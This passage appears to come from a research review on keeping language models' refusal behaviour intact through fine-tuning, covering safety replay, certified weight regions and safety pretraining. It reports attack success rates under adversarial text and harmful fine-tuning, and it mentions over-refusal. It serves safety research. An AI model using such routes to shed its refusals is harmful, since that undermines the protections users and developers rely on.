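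The weak result for mixed-in safety data is harder to reconcile with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, whose supervised replay used a similar share of safety data and nearly eliminated harmful compliance after three tasks. The measures differ, since the SafeAnchor score averages refusals with truthfulness and freedom from social bias, which refusal examples don't teach. That can't fully explain the discrepancy, because the model trained on mixed data refused 49.3% of harmful requests when Guo, Wu and Yiu added text optimised to defeat refusals, compared with 78.4% for SafeAnchor. The two studies also used different safety examples, and swapping them would show how much the choice of examples matters.

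Guo, Wu and Yiu also don't report over-refusal in their main results. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found large differences in over-refusal between models that performed equally well on tasks, so SafeAnchor may over-refuse despite its high score.

### Why replay works here and failed in the games

Replaying crashes more often did not stop the DQN that Lipton and colleagues trained from crashing again, yet replaying a few hundred stored refusals during fine-tuning protects a language model's refusal behavior. The main difference is probably what each model learns from its stored examples.

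A stored refusal contains the correct response to the request. The first few tokens usually determine whether the model refuses, so training on them corrects the decision directly. But training on a stored crash corrects only the last move, and the agent still has to work out what it should have done earlier.

The stored examples also resemble the test more closely for a language model than for an agent that acts in an environment. A language model's harmful requests come from users, so forgetting how to refuse doesn't change which requests it receives. An agent that forgets a danger moves into new states, where stored examples of its old crashes may not help much. The Blocker in Road Runner failed in this way when the agent reached an unfamiliar corner of the screen.

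If this explanation is right, replay should work much better for game agents than oversampling crashes did if researchers store the 20 states before each crash with the safe action for each, and train the agent to copy those actions. Safety replay may also be limited for language models that act through tools, because when harm builds up over many harmless-looking steps, a stored refusal of the final step may come too late, just as a penalty five moves before the pole fell came too late in Cart-Pole.

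Replay keeps harmful requests in the training data, which avoids the long absence that leaves refusals open to interference, just as interleaved learning protected the old facts in the penguin network. But the animal experiments suggest another limit, because if refusal depends on context as extinction does, replay should protect it mainly in settings like those of the stored examples. Supervised replay kept the attack success rate at or below 2.5% on both Mistral and Llama across four sets of harmful requests. However, all four sets consisted of direct text requests, and none tested tools, long conversations or attacks adapted to the defence. Storing refusals from chats, tool use and long documents might help, just as extinction in several rooms reduces renewal in rats.

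### What a guarantee can cover

With all of these methods, a developer must test the model again after every update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes certifying in advance a region of weights where every model meets a chosen standard, such as 90% accuracy on an old task. Any later update must stay inside that region.

In the simplest version, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. If a weight may range from 0.3 to 0.6 and fine-tuning moves it to 0.9, the method sets it back to 0.6. To certify the box, the method calculates the worst output that any combination of permitted weights could produce on each test example. An optimiser then makes the box as large as it can while still meeting the standard, because a larger box leaves more room to learn. For several old tasks, the updated weights have to stay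 where all the boxes overlap.

The guarantee holds whatever data or training method someone uses for the update, even if the data are malicious. It does depend on several conditions:

- The original model must already meet the standard.
- The performance measure must have fixed limits, as accuracy does.
- The test examples must be independent random draws from the situations that the guarantee is meant to cover.
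- The standard calculation requires activation functions that never decrease as their input grows, although there are ways to relax this.

The third condition makes rare failures expensive to rule out. For an error rate measured on N examples, the worst-case rate in the sample must be below the permitted rate by at least

√(log(1/β) / (2N)),

where β is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires a measured worst case of 6.1% or less. To certify a rate of 1%, a developer would need almost 15,000 examples even if the worst case contained no errors at all. As with the rat and the shock generator, a rare danger takes many observations to exclude.

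The certificate also covers only the situations the examples came from. A model certified on chat requests could still fail when it uses tools, just as a rat that is calm in the extinction room may freeze in another. The guarantee concerns only the old standard, so a method that never changed the model would satisfy it without learning anything.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers and on single-layer classifiers that used fixed text representations from language models. One text classifier learned to detect hate speech in one dataset, then adapted to others while keeping a certified minimum accuracy on the first. They did not certify a model that writes text. Their worst-case calculation becomes less precise as networks get deeper and wider, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. Extending the guarantee to a language model's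 refusals would therefore require a much more precise calculation.

### Teaching safety before fine-tuning begins

If safety training suppresses an older habit of answering, as extinction suppresses fear, one remedy is to keep the habit from forming by removing harmful material from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Two recent experiments suggest that removal alone is not enough.

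Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained some models on safe text only. For the others, they added material about harmful subjects, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. This material was rewritten to explain the risks or turned into requests with refusals. Before any later safety training, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe.

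After fine-tuning on harmless maths, the models that first saw the safety data at the 20% point were the safest under ordinary text generation. Models that saw it from the beginning got more of it but were no safer, so the amount of data can't explain the result. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a general grasp of language, though they didn't test this. Starting earlier also made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

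*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how harmful abilities can arise from harmless facts. The researchers built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model could learn that a drug causes heart failure, which is useful to a doctor, but had to refuse to name a drug that would cause it. Even when the researchers removed every example that went from a harmful effect to the drug that causes it, the model could work out the answers, and after harmless fine-tuning it gave them in 43.2% of cases. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought that rate close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

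Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a short verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each passage of the training text. The model learns to produce these verdicts as it writes and to stop after an "Unsafe" one. In the artificial world, this reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2.2% and kept accuracy on safe questions at 75.0%. The model keeps practising recognising danger throughout its training, much as replay makes it do later.

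In a related experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed how the training text portrays AI. Models trained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems gave misaligned responses 9% of the time after the usual later training, compared with 34% for models trained without it. This shows that an early influence can survive safety training, but the experiment did not test whether refusals survive a user's fine-tuning.

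A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with safety reflection complied with almost no harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless maths data. But Li, Tang and colleagues had mixed about 30 examples from its earlier training into that data and changed the format of each prompt so that the model began with a verdict. Without these two measures, the attack success rate rose to 20.75%. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it rose from 7% to 79.5%. A company that does the fine-tuning itself can apply both measures, but it can't make others apply them once it has released the model's weights.
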